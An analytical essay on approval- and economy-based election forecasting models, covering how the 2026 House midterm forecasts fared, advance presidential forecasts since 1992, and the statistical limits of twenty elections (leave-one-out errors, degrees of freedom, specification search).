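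One forecast makes it possible to estimate the number of seats per point. FiftyPlusOne's *Election forecast* (2026), published in August, had a median Democratic lead of 7 points and a median of 230 seats. If a 4-point lead brings half the House, or 217.5 seats, then the next three points bring 12.5 seats. That gives

Democratic seats = 217.5 + 4.2 × (lead − 4)

One point of lead is half a point of two-party vote share, so this amounts to about 8.4 seats per point of vote share. That figure allows a rough check on Tufte's slope. If a point of approval is worth 1.15 seats, it should be worth 0.14 points of vote share (1.15 / 8.4), which is close to the 0.133 Tufte found. The agreement is partly luck, since the number of seats per point has varied so much.

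### Two presidents at 40 percent

Trump in 2018 and Biden in 2022 both had about 40 percent approval in Gallup's last poll before the midterms. A forecast based on approval alone predicts that each president's party would lose 36 or 37 House seats. Republicans actually lost 40 seats in 2018, while Democrats lost only nine in 2022.

Presidents were much more popular at the other mild midterms. RealClearWire's *Will 2026 Be a Normal Midterm* (2026) counts eight midterms since 1914 in which the president's party gained seats or lost fewer than ten. In the five before 2022 that had approval polls, the president's rating ranged from 58 to 66 percent.

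Adding the economy makes 2022 harder to explain. Masket's equation predicts a loss of 46 seats for a president's party with 40 percent approval, 222 seats and no income growth. Real incomes fell sharply, so the predicted loss should be even larger. The model therefore misses by at least 37 seats, even though Masket used the 2022 election to estimate it. Including 2022 also weakens the estimated effect of income, because the president's party did fairly well despite the fall in real incomes.

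Part of the error was in the vote forecast, and part came from converting votes to seats. The Democrats went from a 3-point lead in the 2020 House vote to a deficit of just under 3 points in 2022. At 4.2 seats per point, they would have lost about 25 seats. They lost nine, helped by how their votes were spread across districts and by the new boundaries drawn after the 2020 census.

The RealClearWire article attributes the 2022 vote to mail voting rules in competitive states and the Democrats' advantage in money and organization. Other analysts point to the Supreme Court's decision ending the constitutional right to abortion, or to weak candidates whom Trump had endorsed. A model with a variable for any of these would fit 2022 very well, but one such election isn't enough to show which explanation is right.

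### What forecasters expected in 2026

The political science journal *PS* published an issue with 17 studies for the 2026 midterms. *Forecasting the 2026 US Midterms* (Scott 2026) reported on October 15 that all 12 House predictions in the issue favored the Democrats. The Democrats did win the House, but they needed to gain only three seats and the president's party usually loses seats at midterms, so the size of their gain is a much better test of the predictions.

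Forecasts of the Democrats' vote share were too low. Bitecofer (2026) reports in *Want to Know What Happens in November* that Silver Bulletin's polling average in early September had the Democrats 6.6 points ahead on the generic ballot and Trump's net approval at −19.5. By election day, ElectIt, a team from Harvard and Caltech, was using an estimated lead of 8.8 points. From this the team expected the Democrats to win about 54.0 percent of the two-party vote, as Fisher reports, but they won 57.2 percent.

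An error of 3.2 points is large for an expectation formed on election day. The Economist reports that, across all midterms since 1942, its model's estimates missed by an average of 0.9 points on election day and 1.4 points 190 days before. ElectIt had reason to be cautious about the polls, which in 2020 showed the Democrats about 7 points ahead on the generic ballot when the actual lead was 3. In 2026 the polls instead underestimated the Democrats' margin.

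The August forecast from FiftyPlusOne was also too low. It gave a median lead of 7 points, plus or minus 5, so the actual lead of 14.2 points was outside its range. *Explaining and Predicting the Two-Party Mid-Term House Vote Share* (Fair, 2026) extends the economic approach of Fair's presidential equation to the House vote. Fair's theory requires only that some swing voters respond to the economy, even if everyone else always votes for the same party.

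Some of the seat forecasts give a Republican loss and others give a total for one party, so the table converts them all to Democratic totals. Predicted gains are added to the 215 seats the Democrats won in 2024. All the forecasts except the first come from the *PS* issue.

| Seat forecast | Uses approval? | Prediction | Democratic seats implied | Seats too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masket, in Political Wire | Yes | Democrats gain 46 | 261 | About 0 |
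| Quinn and colleagues | Yes | Republicans lose about 42 | 257 | 3–5 |
| Tien and Lewis-Beck (2026), in *Political Economy Forecasts* | Yes | Republicans lose 17 to 33 | 232–248 | 12–30 |
| Algara, Hale and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting a Democratic Resurgence* | Yes | Republicans win 196 | 239 | 21–23 |
| Whiteley (2026), in *Forecasting the US Midterm Congressional Elections Without Poll Data* | No | Democrats win 237 | 237 | 23–25 |
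| Carson and Whitford (2026), in *The Transmission Problem* | Probably | Republicans win 205 | 230 | 30–32 |

The two closest forecasts came from simple models that combine approval with the economy. Quinn and colleagues updated Lewis-Beck and Rice's model of seat changes, using their own substitute for Gallup's ratings. The February version of Lewis-Beck and Tien's two-predictor model, which forecast a loss of 49 seats, would also have been within four seats of the result.

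Tien and Lewis-Beck's published forecasts were further off. Their baseline model uses approval and income growth, plus a variable for the sequence of presidential terms. They then adjusted it for local conditions and tried versions with candidate quality and time in office. The resulting forecasts spanned 16 seats, and the actual result was well beyond the upper end of that range. The range leaves out the error that all the versions share, so it is not a prediction interval.

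Algara and colleagues predicted seats from the generic ballot, net approval, whether the election is a midterm, and the partisanship of the median seat. They had tested the model with 34 forecasts for each chamber, each using only information from before the election. Their 95 percent prediction interval was 160 to 221 Republican seats, which included the actual result.

Much of the forecast's miss may come from using early polls. It assumed a Republican deficit of 3 points on the generic ballot, but the election-day estimate was 8.8. That 5.8-point gap in the margin equals 2.9 points of vote share. In the 2024 version of the model, each point of generic ballot share went with about 9.6 House seats. At that rate, using the election-day estimate would lower the forecast by 28 seats, from 196 to 168, which would have been about six too low. The 2026 coefficients may differ, but the forecast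 depends heavily on the generic ballot.

Carson and Whitford argue that older structural models belong to a political environment that no longer exists. In House elections from 1976 to 2024, they find that the effect of a district's presidential vote nearly tripled, while campaign spending and challenger quality came to matter much less. They still regard approval, the generic ballot and the economy as relevant, but let the coefficients change as elections become more national. They warn that this change makes forecasts more uncertain. Even so, the lower end of their 80 percent interval was 185 Republican seats, at least ten more than the party won.

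Forecasts that left out approval did no better. Whiteley used congressional elections since the end of the Civil War, far more cases than any approval model can have, and still predicted a gain of only 22 seats. In *Demslide or republican resilience*, Quinlan and Lewis Beck (2026) relied on the parties' long-term record. They gave the Democrats a 78 percent chance of winning the House but expected a "consequential but bounded gain". In *A District-Level Forecast of the 2026 U.S. House of Representatives Midterm Elections*, Enns, Farah and colleagues (2026) put the chance at 9 in 10.

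Many observers expected the new district maps to limit Democratic gains. In September, the German Marshall Fund's *The US Midterm Elections Enter the Homestretch* (2026) suggested a limit of perhaps 15 to 20 seats. Brookings' *Democrats on track to outperform 2026 House forecasts* (2026) predicted a larger gain, but still only 25 to 30 seats.

### Skill or offsetting errors

Masket's equation, which uses approval and income, gives a loss of about 46 seats for both 2022 and 2026. The actual losses were nine in 2022 and between 45 and 47 in 2026. Because the equation missed the large difference between the two elections, its almost exact forecast for 2026 is only limited evidence that approval and income explain that result.

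When several models forecast the same election, at least one is fairly likely to come close to the result by chance. At 36 percent approval, the prediction from approval alone has errors with a standard deviation of about 19 seats. A model with errors that large will come within five seats of the result about one time in five, so one or two forecasts that close out of six would be unremarkable. Two of the six in the table came that close, and they share most of their predictors.

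Another possibility is that both models underestimated the swing against the president's party and the new boundaries offset the error. Neither Masket's equation nor the model of Quinn and colleagues has a term for redistricting. If the new maps saved the Republicans 12 seats, as in the *Washington Post* calculation, they would have lost between 57 and 59 seats with the same votes under the old boundaries. The forecast losses of 46 and 42 seats would then have been between 11 and 17 seats too low.

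Tufte's equation fits that account surprisingly well. It overestimated the Republican vote in 2026 by a little over a point, or about 11 seats at 8.4 seats per point, which is nearly the same as the estimated 12-seat effect of redistricting. Both figures are rough, because a different approval reading would change the vote error and the redistricting estimate is for a much closer election than the one that took place.

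If the new maps instead failed to protect Republicans against a large swing, they may have saved the party only a few seats. Offsetting errors would then explain less of why Masket's forecast came close. The national totals, a Democratic lead of 14.2 points and about 261 seats, fit both possibilities. Democrats may have needed a four-point lead to win half the seats and gained 4.3 more for each further point, or the boundaries may have favored neither party and each point of lead gained them 3.1 seats. Telling which is right requires the votes in each district, recalculated under the 2024 boundaries.

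Masket and Quinn and colleagues predicted seats without predicting votes, so their forecasts can't be checked separately for errors in predicting votes and in converting votes to seats. FiftyPlusOne published both predictions. Its median lead was about 7 points too small, and its median seat total was at least 30 too low. Applying the relationship between lead and seats implied by its August medians and the four-point threshold to the actual lead gives about 260 seats, so nearly all of the seat error came from underestimating the lead. For the 54.0 percent expected from the polls, the same calculation gives 234 seats, which is close to the Democratic totals of 2006 and 2018 but at least 26 fewer than the party actually won.

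## Testing the models against presidential elections

A single accurate forecast may be luck, so judging a model requires many elections. The four common tests differ in how much information the model uses about the election it is predicting.

### From in-sample fit to advance forecasts

In-sample fit is the easiest test and can do little more than identify a useless predictor. The line based on June approval has a mean absolute error of 2.2 points across the 20 elections from 1948 to 2024.

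The leave-one-out test removes each election before predicting it. A straight line doesn't have to be refitted 20 times for this, because

leave-one-out error = residual / (1 − h)

where h = 1/n + (x − x̄)²/Sxx. As before, n is the number of elections, x is approval, x̄ is its average and Sxx is the sum of squared distances from that average. The quantity h measures how strongly an election pulls the line toward itself. In 2012, when approval was close to average, h was 0.05 and the error hardly changes. In 1956 Eisenhower's 73 percent approval gives an h of 0.28, so the residual of −2.5 points becomes an error of −3.5.

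Over all 20 elections, the average error rises from 2.2 points to 2.5. The line predicts the popular-vote winner in 17 of them and gets 1948, 1960 and 1976 wrong. Tien and Lewis-Beck's model, which adds economic growth, has an average leave-one-out error of 2.3 points for the 19 elections through 2020, compared with 2.6 for approval alone. *The Challenge of Forecasting the 2024 Presidential and House Elections* (Lockerbie 2024) replaces approval with people's pessimism about their own finances and the incumbent party's time in office. It reports an average error of 3.3 points for 1956 to 2020, compared with 2.6 for approval alone over the same elections.

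Leaving out an election doesn't undo the choices a forecaster made after seeing its result. Saeki's 5 percent cap on growth, for example, would stay in place when 2020 was dropped, even though the 2020 collapse was the main reason for the cap. Tien and Lewis-Beck's figures show how much this hindsight might matter. Their leave-one-out prediction for Trump in 2020 is 45.3 percent, 2.4 points too low. The forecast they published at the time was 43.3 percent, 4.4 points too low. Because 2020 was the last election in their data, both predictions use only earlier elections, so the two-point difference must come from revised data or changes to the model.

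A stricter test is to fit the line only to elections before the one it predicts. The prediction for 1992, for example, uses the 11 elections from 1948 to 1988. The table shows this test for the June approval line. For comparison, it also gives the average of all earlier election results, which someone with no approval data might guess.

| Election | Two-party vote (%) | Leave-one-out prediction (%) | Prediction from earlier elections (%) | Average of earlier results (%) |
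|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 46.5 | 48.7 | 49.0 | 53.1 |
| 1996 | 54.7 | 53.2 | 53.6 | 52.6 |
| 2000 | 50.3 | 54.6 | 54.8 | 52.7 |
| 2004 | 51.2 | 52.0 | 52.0 | 52.5 |
| 2008 | 46.3 | 45.0 | 45.0 | 52.5 |
| 2012 | 52.0 | 51.6 | 51.7 | 52.1 |
| 2016 | 51.1 | 53.0 | 53.1 | 52.1 |
| 2020 | 47.7 | 48.6 | 48.6 | 52.0 |
| 2024 | 49.3 | 48.5 | 48.5 | 51.8 |

Both tests give an average error of 1.6 points for these nine elections. The stricter one adds almost no error because the slope stays between 0.34 and 0.36 throughout. That is reassuring about the line, but a forecaster in 1992 might have chosen a different model. The American Prospect's *Forecasting Follies* describes one by Michael Lewis-Beck and Tom Rice that combined approval with growth, midterm results and party unity. The model predicted that George H. W. Bush would be reelected with 57.5 percent of the electoral votes, but he received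 31.2 percent.

Only a forecast made before the election rules out hindsight altogether. In 2000 the Washington Examiner's *Picking a Winner, After the Fact* criticized two prominent forecasters, Christopher Wlezien and Thomas Holbrook, because their models had correctly predicted just one election in advance. The rest of their record was "postdiction", meaning predictions of elections that had already happened.

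Advance forecasts also have weaknesses as evidence. They come only every four years, and forecasters often change their models in between, so a forecaster's record is limited evidence about any one equation. According to Brookings' *Why a Presidential Dead Heat in 2000*, forecasters had reformulated many of the models after serious errors in earlier elections.

### The record since 1992

The table covers the two longest-running groups of approval-based forecasts, by Abramowitz and by Lewis-Beck and his coauthors, and two models from 2024. The 1996 and July 2000 figures come from Radio Iowa's *Forecaster calls for a 55 percent chance of Gore presidency* (2000), and the 2004 figures come from Oxford Analytica's *Forecasting models show a Bush win*. An error is the result minus the forecast, so a negative error means the forecast was too high for the president's party. A dash means the source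 gives no date or figure.

| Election | Date | Model | Forecast (%) | Two-party vote (%) | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992–2008 | – | Abramowitz, five elections | – | – | 1.7 on average |
| 1996 | – | Lewis-Beck | 54.8 | 54.7 | −0.1 |
| 2000 | July | Lewis-Beck | 56.4 | 50.3 | −6.1 |
| 2000 | Final forecast | Lewis-Beck and Tien | 56.9 | 50.3 | −6.6 |
| 2004 | – | Abramowitz | 53.7 | 51.2 | −2.5 |
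| 2004 | – | Lewis-Beck and Tien | 49.9 | 51.2 | +1.3 |
| 2012 | April | Hill, Sides and Vavreck | Obama wins | 52.0 | – |
| 2016 | July 29 | Abramowitz | 48.6 | 51.1 | +2.5 |
| 2016 | August 26 | Lewis-Beck and Tien | 51.0 | 51.1 | +0.1 |
| 2020 | October | Lewis-Beck and Tien | 43.3 | 47.7 | +4.4 |
| 2024 | August | Abramowitz | 51.3 | 49.3 | −2.0 |
| 2024 | August 29 | Tien and Lewis-Beck | 48.1 | 49.3 | +1.2 |
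| 2024 | – | Saeki | 52.4 | 49.3 | −3.1 |
| 2024 | August 19 | Algara and colleagues | 47.2 | 49.3 | +2.1 |

Lewis-Beck and Rice's forecast for 1992 and Abramowitz's for 2020 are missing because they predict electoral votes, which can't be compared with a vote share. The 2012 entry is a model by Seth Hill, John Sides and Lynn Vavreck that used growth in the first half of the year, June approval and whether the president was running, according to a passage by Sides on the blog Progress Pond. The April forecast had to use projected values for June approval and second-quarter growth because the actual figures didn't exist yet.

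In 2024 Abramowitz reported that the Time for Change model had an average error of 3.0 points in predicting one party's lead over the other in the 18 presidential elections from 1948 to 2016. This is equal to 1.5 points of vote share. The model was estimated from the same elections, and the article mentions no refitting, so the error measures in-sample fit.

Abramowitz's advance forecasts missed the lead by an average of 3.3 points in the five elections from 1992 to 2008, then by 5.0 in 2016 and 4.1 in 2024. The average for all seven is 3.7 points, about a fifth larger than the in-sample figure. The 15 forecasts from all the models in the table, counting only the final forecast for 2000, missed the lead by an average of 4.2 points, or 2.1 points of vote share.

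The two averages, 3.0 and 3.7 points, cover different periods, which may help explain why the increase is smaller than one might expect for a model with three predictors and so few elections. The elections from 1948 to 2016 include the landslides of 1964, 1972 and 1984, which are hard to predict, and there have been no similar landslides since 1992.

### 2000: a comfortable win that didn't happen

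In May 2000, Lewis-Beck said of the coming election, "It's not even going to be close." The economy was growing quickly, and 55 percent of Americans approved of Bill Clinton in June. Forecasts of Al Gore's share of the two-party vote ranged from 52.8 to 60.3 percent, and Gore won 50.3. Campbell's *Taking Stock of the Forecasts of the 2000 Presidential Election* calls it "not a good election" for the models, even though all of them correctly predicted that Gore would win a majority of the two-party vote.

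The Los Angeles Times' *Flaw in the Anointment* reports that Abramowitz blamed the miss on Ralph Nader, the Green Party candidate, who cost Gore a percentage point according to exit polls. Even with that point added back to Gore's total, the lowest forecast was about a point and a half too high. Lewis-Beck and Tien called the result a random shock and wrote that Gore's total "should have been much higher than it was", an explanation that could be true but that a forecaster could give for any miss.

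Larry Bartels and John Zaller offered a more interesting defense in March 2001. As quoted in Freethought Blogs' *Fundamentals models for presidential elections* (2012), they ran 48 regression models and found that, taken together, these pointed to a close election, so there was "nothing special" about 2000 to explain. Their work suggests the published models had put too much weight on particular measures of prosperity or popularity. But it appeared four months after the vote, so it doesn't show that anyone could have known before the election which 48 models to average.

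Approval was a large part of the problem. The June approval line, fitted only to elections through 1996, gives Gore 54.8 percent, which is 4.5 points too high. Adding the 2000 result lowers the prediction for another president with 55 percent approval only to 54.4 percent, because 2000 is one of 14 elections in the data.

### 2016: the right president and the wrong vote

In 2016, Abramowitz's model overestimated Trump's share of the two-party vote by 2.5 points. It predicted that he would win the popular vote, which he lost, although he became president. The model had Hillary Clinton losing because the Democrats were seeking a third term and so didn't get the first-term bonus, not because of Barack Obama's popularity. The June approval line alone gives her 53.1 percent, two points more than she won.

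The other forecasters mostly did well. *In forecasting the 2016 election result, modelers had a good year* (Tien and Lewis-Beck, 2016) lists 11 forecasts, made a median of 78 days before the election. Tien and Lewis-Beck's own forecast was almost exact, and only one of the 11 missed by more than two and a half points. The 11 forecasts averaged 50.8 percent for Clinton, within half a point of the final result.

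The comparison with polls depends on which vote count is used. A week after the election, Clinton had 50.5 percent of the two-party vote. *How Accurate Were the Political Science Forecasts of the 2016 Presidential Election?* (Sabato's Crystal Ball, 2016) used that count and concluded that half of the ten individual forecasts had beaten the final polling average, which implied 51.8 percent. Her final share was 51.1 percent, which reduces the polls' error from 1.3 points to 0.7. Measured against that share, only three of the ten forecasts were clearly closer than the polls, and two more were about level. That is still a good result for forecasts made two months or more in advance, but the early count also understated Abramowitz's error, which was 2.5 points rather than 1.9.

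### 2020: approval without the economy

Abramowitz's decision to forecast from net approval alone worked well in 2020. The model correctly predicted a Biden win and missed Trump's total by only 13 electoral votes. That accuracy was partly luck, because a model with a standard error of about 92 electoral votes should come that close only about one time in nine.

Abramowitz wrote in Sabato's Crystal Ball (2020) that the ten popular-vote forecasts published in *PS* that October averaged 47.9 percent for Trump, which was almost exactly right. The individual forecasts varied widely. Lockerbie predicted that Trump would win by more than ten points. Lewis-Beck and Tien underestimated him by 164 electoral votes, even though they had already replaced the drop in output in their model with a much milder one. A second model that Lewis-Beck worked on, based on whom people expected to win, overestimated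 Trump by 114 electoral votes.

Abramowitz concluded that forecasters should change or abandon a model when its prediction is clearly out of line with reality. That was sensible advice in the spring of 2020, and the results supported it. But following it makes the models harder to test. Abramowitz doubted the model in 2016, replaced it in 2020 and returned to something close to the original in 2024. Someone who knows when to override a model may forecast well, but that success is only partly evidence for the model.

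### 2024: equal misses on either side of 50 percent

Joe Biden withdrew from the race on July 21, 2024, four days after the deadline for articles in the *PS* election issue, and the journal let forecasters update their work. Mongrain and Stegmaier (2024), in *Introduction to Forecasting the 2024 US Elections*, put the average forecast for Kamala Harris at 50.3 percent of the two-party vote, and she won 49.3 percent.

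Abramowitz forecast 51.3 percent for Harris, and Algara and colleagues forecast 47.2 percent. Abramowitz was too high and Algara and colleagues were too low, each by just over two points. Only Algara and colleagues picked the winner, because Abramowitz's overestimate put Harris above 50 percent. Her actual share was just above the top of Algara and colleagues' published 95 percent interval, which was too narrow. Their error was also larger than their tests had suggested, since their leave-one-out errors averaged 1.3 points for the elections from 2000 to 2020.

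Saeki's forecast of 52.4 percent was the least accurate of the four approval-based forecasts, although using real growth would have cut its error from 3.1 points to 1.4. Tien and Lewis-Beck's forecast of 48.1 percent was the most accurate of the four, but the June approval line would have been closer, at 48.5 percent.

The most accurate vote forecast in the *PS* issue, Lockerbie's 49.1 percent for Harris, didn't use presidential approval. Largely the same model had produced one of the worst forecasts of 2020.

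### Silver's review and the replies

In March 2012 Nate Silver, the founder of FiveThirtyEight, compared forecasts for the five presidential elections from 1992 to 2008 with their results. He found that models based on "fundamentals" had "almost no predictive power at all", although some were said to explain as much as 90 percent of the variation in past votes. In the passage quoted by The American Prospect, he reports no relationship between the vote these models forecast for the president's party and the vote it received. His remedy was to include polls of voting intention.

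Sides replied that most people only want to know who will win. Of the 58 forecasts in Silver's review, 85 percent picked the winner, according to the passage quoted in The Dish's *What Decides An Election?* (2012). That figure is less impressive than it sounds because the forecasts covered only five elections, and forecasters using similar data tend to be right or wrong together. Sides also accepted several of Silver's specific criticisms in Good Authority's *How I Think About Presidential Elections Forecasts* (2012).

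The political scientist Jonathan Bernstein thought that the poor average came from mixing good models with bad ones. In *Notes on a Nerdfight* (Plain Blog About Politics, 2012), he picked out three models whose forecasts of the lead missed by an average of 3.3 points (Abramowitz), 3.7 (Wlezien and Erikson) and 4.6 (Hibbs). Lockerbie's three forecasts missed by 19.3, 12.6 and 8.9 points. Bernstein repeatedly warned that the best three might just have been lucky, since it is easy to find good forecasters once the results are known.

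Later elections partly support that warning. Abramowitz's errors in 2016 and 2024 were both larger than the earlier average. Lockerbie's forecast of the lead was off by less than a point and a half in both of those years, but it had a very large error in 2020. Some models may really be better than others, but their ranking from 1992 to 2008 was a poor predictor of their later accuracy.

Bernstein also recalled that the government had substantially revised its economic figures after three of the five elections. A model may therefore forecast an election badly because the early figures were wrong, then look better when someone refits it with the revised ones. Approval ratings have an advantage here because pollsters don't normally revise them.

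Silver's finding of no relationship doesn't hold for approval alone. Over the same five elections, the predictions of the June approval line, fitted each time to earlier elections, have a correlation of 0.79 with the results. That is below the roughly 0.88 needed to pass the usual significance test with five elections. Brookings' *What do the models say about who will win in November* also finds that models with a measure of public opinion, such as midyear approval, have done better on average than those without one. In 2004, for example, Fair and Lockerbie did not use approval, and both gave George W. Bush more than 57 percent of the two-party vote, over six points too high.

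In *Dickinson and Silver Take Two* (2012), the political scientist Matthew Dickinson conceded "a degree of truth" in Silver's criticism but attributed much of the disagreement to the models' purpose and transparency. A model meant to explain elections can be useful even if polls predict the vote better. That is a fair defense of the research, but it doesn't address Silver's criticism of forecasters who presented a high R² as a sign of accuracy.

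### Two rules that need no model

A forecast is useful only if it beats simple guesses, such as that the president's party will always get 50 percent, or that it will get the average of its past results. June approval clearly beats both over all 20 elections. In leave-one-out form, it misses by 2.5 points, compared with 3.9 for the 50 percent guess and 4.2 for the average-based guess.

The comparison is harder for the advance forecasts, because elections since 1992 have been closer. The next table gives average errors in points of vote share. Each row covers only the elections for which that group's errors are available. These are 1992 to 2008, 2016 and 2024 for Abramowitz, and 1996 to 2004 and 2016 to 2024 for Lewis-Beck and his coauthors.

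| Forecaster | Elections | Advance forecasts | Always 50% | Average of earlier results | June approval line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abramowitz | 7 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| Lewis-Beck and coauthors | 6 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 1.7 |

Abramowitz's forecasts were more accurate than guessing either the average of past results or 50 percent every time, though the 50 percent rule's error was within half a point of his. Forecasts by Lewis-Beck and his coauthors were only as accurate as the average of past results and less accurate than the 50 percent rule. Most of their total error comes from 2000 and 2020. Without 2000, their average error falls to 1.4 points and the 50 percent rule's rises to 2.0, making their forecasts more accurate than the rule.

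Adding other predictors does not beat the June approval line in either row. The comparison is a little unfair to the forecasters, who had to make their predictions in advance, often with preliminary data. Even the approval line has barely beaten the 50 percent rule since 2000, and fitting it only to earlier elections shrinks that advantage further.

### Picking the winner and predicting the vote

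The 50 percent rule can predict a vote share quite well without indicating who will win. A forecast can also get the winner right but miss the vote share by several points, as in 2020, when Lewis-Beck and Tien correctly predicted that Trump would lose but were off by 4.4 points. In 2004, they wrongly predicted that Bush would narrowly lose the popular vote with 49.9 percent, but their error was only 1.3 points. That was about half the error of Abramowitz's forecast, which had the winner right.

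How often a model picks the winner depends heavily on how close the elections are. Almost any forecaster with a typical error of two points would have called 1984 correctly, but almost none could have been relied on to call 2000 or 2024. Counting correct winners also ignores most of the information in a forecast. Average error is a better measure for comparing models, even if readers mainly want to know who will be president.

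The Electoral College can separate the two even when the vote forecast is perfect. Tien and Lewis-Beck convert the popular vote into electoral votes with a second equation, fitted to the elections from 1948 to 2020:

electoral vote share = −195.2 + 4.82 × two-party vote share

For 2024, the equation converts the forecast of 48.1 percent of the vote for Harris into 197 electoral votes. It converts her actual share of 49.3 percent into 228, and she won 226, so nearly all of the error came from the vote forecast. The equation itself fails for 2016, when it converts Clinton's actual 51.1 percent of the vote into 275 electoral votes, enough to win, although the states she carried had only 232.

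## How much twenty elections can show

Abramowitz's seven advance forecasts missed the vote by 1.8 points on average, and the six by Lewis-Beck and his coauthors missed by 2.3. This difference is weak evidence that Abramowitz has the better model. If one forecaster's errors had a standard deviation of 3 points and another's had one of 4, the worse forecaster would still have the better record after seven elections about one time in four. The shortage of elections also limits how precisely anyone can estimate the models.

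### Degrees of freedom

Any two points lie on a straight line, so two elections can't show how far results fall from it. Each further election adds one piece of information about the residuals. The number of these pieces, called the degrees of freedom, equals the number of elections minus the number of coefficients, counting the intercept. The line fitted to June approval has 20 − 2 = 18 degrees of freedom. An equation with 19 predictors would have none, and would fit all 20 results exactly even if every predictor were useless.

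The June approval line has a residual standard deviation of about 3.1 points, and this figure is itself an estimate. Call the true value σ. If residuals follow a bell curve, 18 × 3.1² / σ² has a chi-squared distribution with 18 degrees of freedom, which lies between 8.2 and 31.5 in 95 percent of samples. The 95 percent range for σ therefore runs from

3.1 × √(18/31.5) = 2.3 to 3.1 × √(18/8.2) = 4.6

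With σ at the low end of its range, 95 percent of results would fall within 4.5 points of the true line, compared with 9 points at the high end. For a president with 50 percent approval in June, the line forecasts 52.6 percent of the vote. The chance that the president's party wins the popular vote would then be 86 percent with the smaller σ and 71 percent with the larger one. The 79 percent given earlier averages over such possibilities.

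Extra predictors use up degrees of freedom. Each prediction interval width in the table is an average over the elections in the data, calculated as if every model had a residual standard deviation of 3.1 points.

| Predictors | Degrees of freedom | Range for the true residual standard deviation | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 2.3 to 4.6 | ±6.8 |
| 3 | 16 | 2.3 to 4.7 | ±7.2 |
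| 5 | 14 | 2.3 to 4.9 | ±7.6 |

A model with five predictors has to reduce the residual standard deviation from 3.1 points to 2.8 just to give a prediction interval as narrow as the one from approval alone. More elections will help very slowly, since estimating the residual standard deviation to within 10 percent would take about 190 elections, or nearly 800 years.

Twenty elections are enough to establish that approval predicts the vote. The slope of the June approval line is six times its standard error, and if approval and the vote were unrelated, a slope that steep would turn up in far fewer than one in 10,000 samples. The data are much less informative about how large the errors are and which version of the model is best.

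### 180 ways to build the model

A forecaster can measure the president's popularity by the approval rating, net approval or approval among people with an opinion, and can take the reading in June, in July, over the third quarter or just before the election. For economic growth, the forecaster can use second-quarter GDP, half-year GNP, Saeki's capped figure or Hibbs's income growth over the whole term, or can leave growth out. The data can start in 1948, 1952 or 1956. These choices give 3 × 4 × 5 × 3 = 180 defensible specifications. Deciding whether to add a first-term variable and whether to keep the 2020 election brings the total to 720.

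Many of these specifications give nearly the same forecast, but they don't fit past elections equally well. How well each one fits depends partly on how good it is and partly on luck, meaning how its measures happen to line up with the residuals of these 20 elections. The best fit is usually due partly to good luck, which won't carry over to the next election.

Picking the best of many predictors can improve an equation's fit to past elections even when all of them are useless. The June approval line has an R² of 0.66 and a residual standard deviation of 3.05 points. If we try adding 20 unrelated series of random numbers to it, one at a time, the best of the 20 will typically raise R² to about 0.74 and cut the residual standard deviation to 2.74. That series will also pass the usual significance test about two times in three. In new elections, though, the equation that includes it would have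 errors with a standard deviation of about 3.5 points, compared with 3.2 for approval alone.

Tien and Lewis-Beck's equation, which uses approval and growth, has an R² of 0.75 and a residual standard deviation of 2.76, almost the same as approval plus the best-fitting of 20 random series. Because a modest search could produce as large an improvement in fit by chance, much of the case for including growth has to rest on the reasons forecasters had to expect an effect before they looked at the data.

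### Abramowitz's polarization adjustment

In July 2012, Abramowitz wrote in Sabato's Crystal Ball that the Time for Change model had overestimated the winner's share of the vote in each of the last four elections. In 1996, it predicted almost 57 percent for Bill Clinton, who received less than 55. Abramowitz blamed polarization, arguing that fewer voters were willing to cross party lines, so favorable conditions helped a candidate less than before. Those four elections had also produced the closest margins and the smallest swings of any four consecutive elections in a century.

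The revised equation, estimated from the 16 elections since the Second World War, was

vote share = 46.9 + 0.105 × net approval + 0.635 × growth + 5.22 × first term − 2.76 × polarization

The polarization variable is 0 before 1996. From then on it is 1 if a first-term president is running or the president's net approval is above zero, and −1 if no first-term president is running and net approval is below zero. It equals 1 in 1996, 2000 and 2004, and −1 in 2008. Its sign matches the direction of the original model's error in all four elections. Abramowitz reported that the variable was statistically significant and that the equation with it came within 0.2 points of the result in both 1996 and 2004.

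A variable designed around four known errors will reduce them. Even if the original model had no bias, all four errors would be in the same direction about one time in eight. The adjustment left 11 degrees of freedom.

The adjustment has a mixed record in later elections. In late August 2012 the revised model gave Barack Obama 50.6 percent, according to Abramowitz's review of that forecast, and he won 52.0. The forecast implies that Abramowitz entered growth of about 1.6 percent, which would give 52.8 percent in the original equation, so the adjustment increased the error from 0.8 points to 1.4. By 2016 Abramowitz was using three predictors again. His forecast was 2.5 points too low for Hillary Clinton, and because Obama's net approval was positive, the polarization term would have lowered it by nearly three more. In 2024 the term would have helped. The 2012 equation gives Kamala Harris 49.2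 percent if she counts as a first-term incumbent and 49.5 if she doesn't, and she received 49.3. The model that Abramowitz published that year had no polarization term, accounted for 86 percent of the variation in past votes and forecast 51.3.

Abramowitz pointed to surveys in which the share of Americans who saw a strong difference between the parties rose from about 50 percent in 1952 to about 75 percent in 2004. *The 2012 Election*, a commentary drawing on the political scientist Morris Fiorina, objects that this confuses polarized choices with polarized voters. People may see a bigger difference because the candidates have moved apart. If so, more moderate candidates could bring back larger swings, and a permanent correction would be a mistake.

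### What to do with 2020

Forecasters have handled the economy's fall in the second quarter of 2020 in at least three ways. Abramowitz dropped the 2020 election when estimating the 2024 model. Saeki kept it and capped the fall at 5 percent. Tien and Lewis-Beck also kept it but changed the half-year growth figure from −5.4 percent to −4.14, three times the worst earlier figure of −1.38.

The data offer no basis for choosing between a factor of three, a cap of 5 percent and complete exclusion. The choice hardly matters when approval is the only predictor, since leaving out 2020 moves the slope from 0.336 to 0.333. It matters a great deal for growth, because the cap multiplies the growth coefficient in Saeki's equation by seven.

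Dropping an election because a predictor had an extreme value is less suspect than dropping it because the result was surprising. Abramowitz argued that voters would not blame the government for the pandemic recession. That argument would have applied whether Trump had won or lost, so it doesn't automatically make the model look better. Sigelman's decision to recalculate without 1972 was riskier, because approval predicted that election unusually badly and removing the largest residual always improves the fit.

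### Stating the uncertainty honestly

Standard formulas for the prediction interval assume that the forecaster considered only one specification. Lauderdale and Linzer (2015), in *Under-performing, over-performing, or just performing?*, argue that most structural forecasts overstate how much forecasters can learn from past elections about the next one. They find that forecasters generally overlook error from uncertainty in the coefficients, the choice of specification, and the conversion of popular votes into electoral votes.

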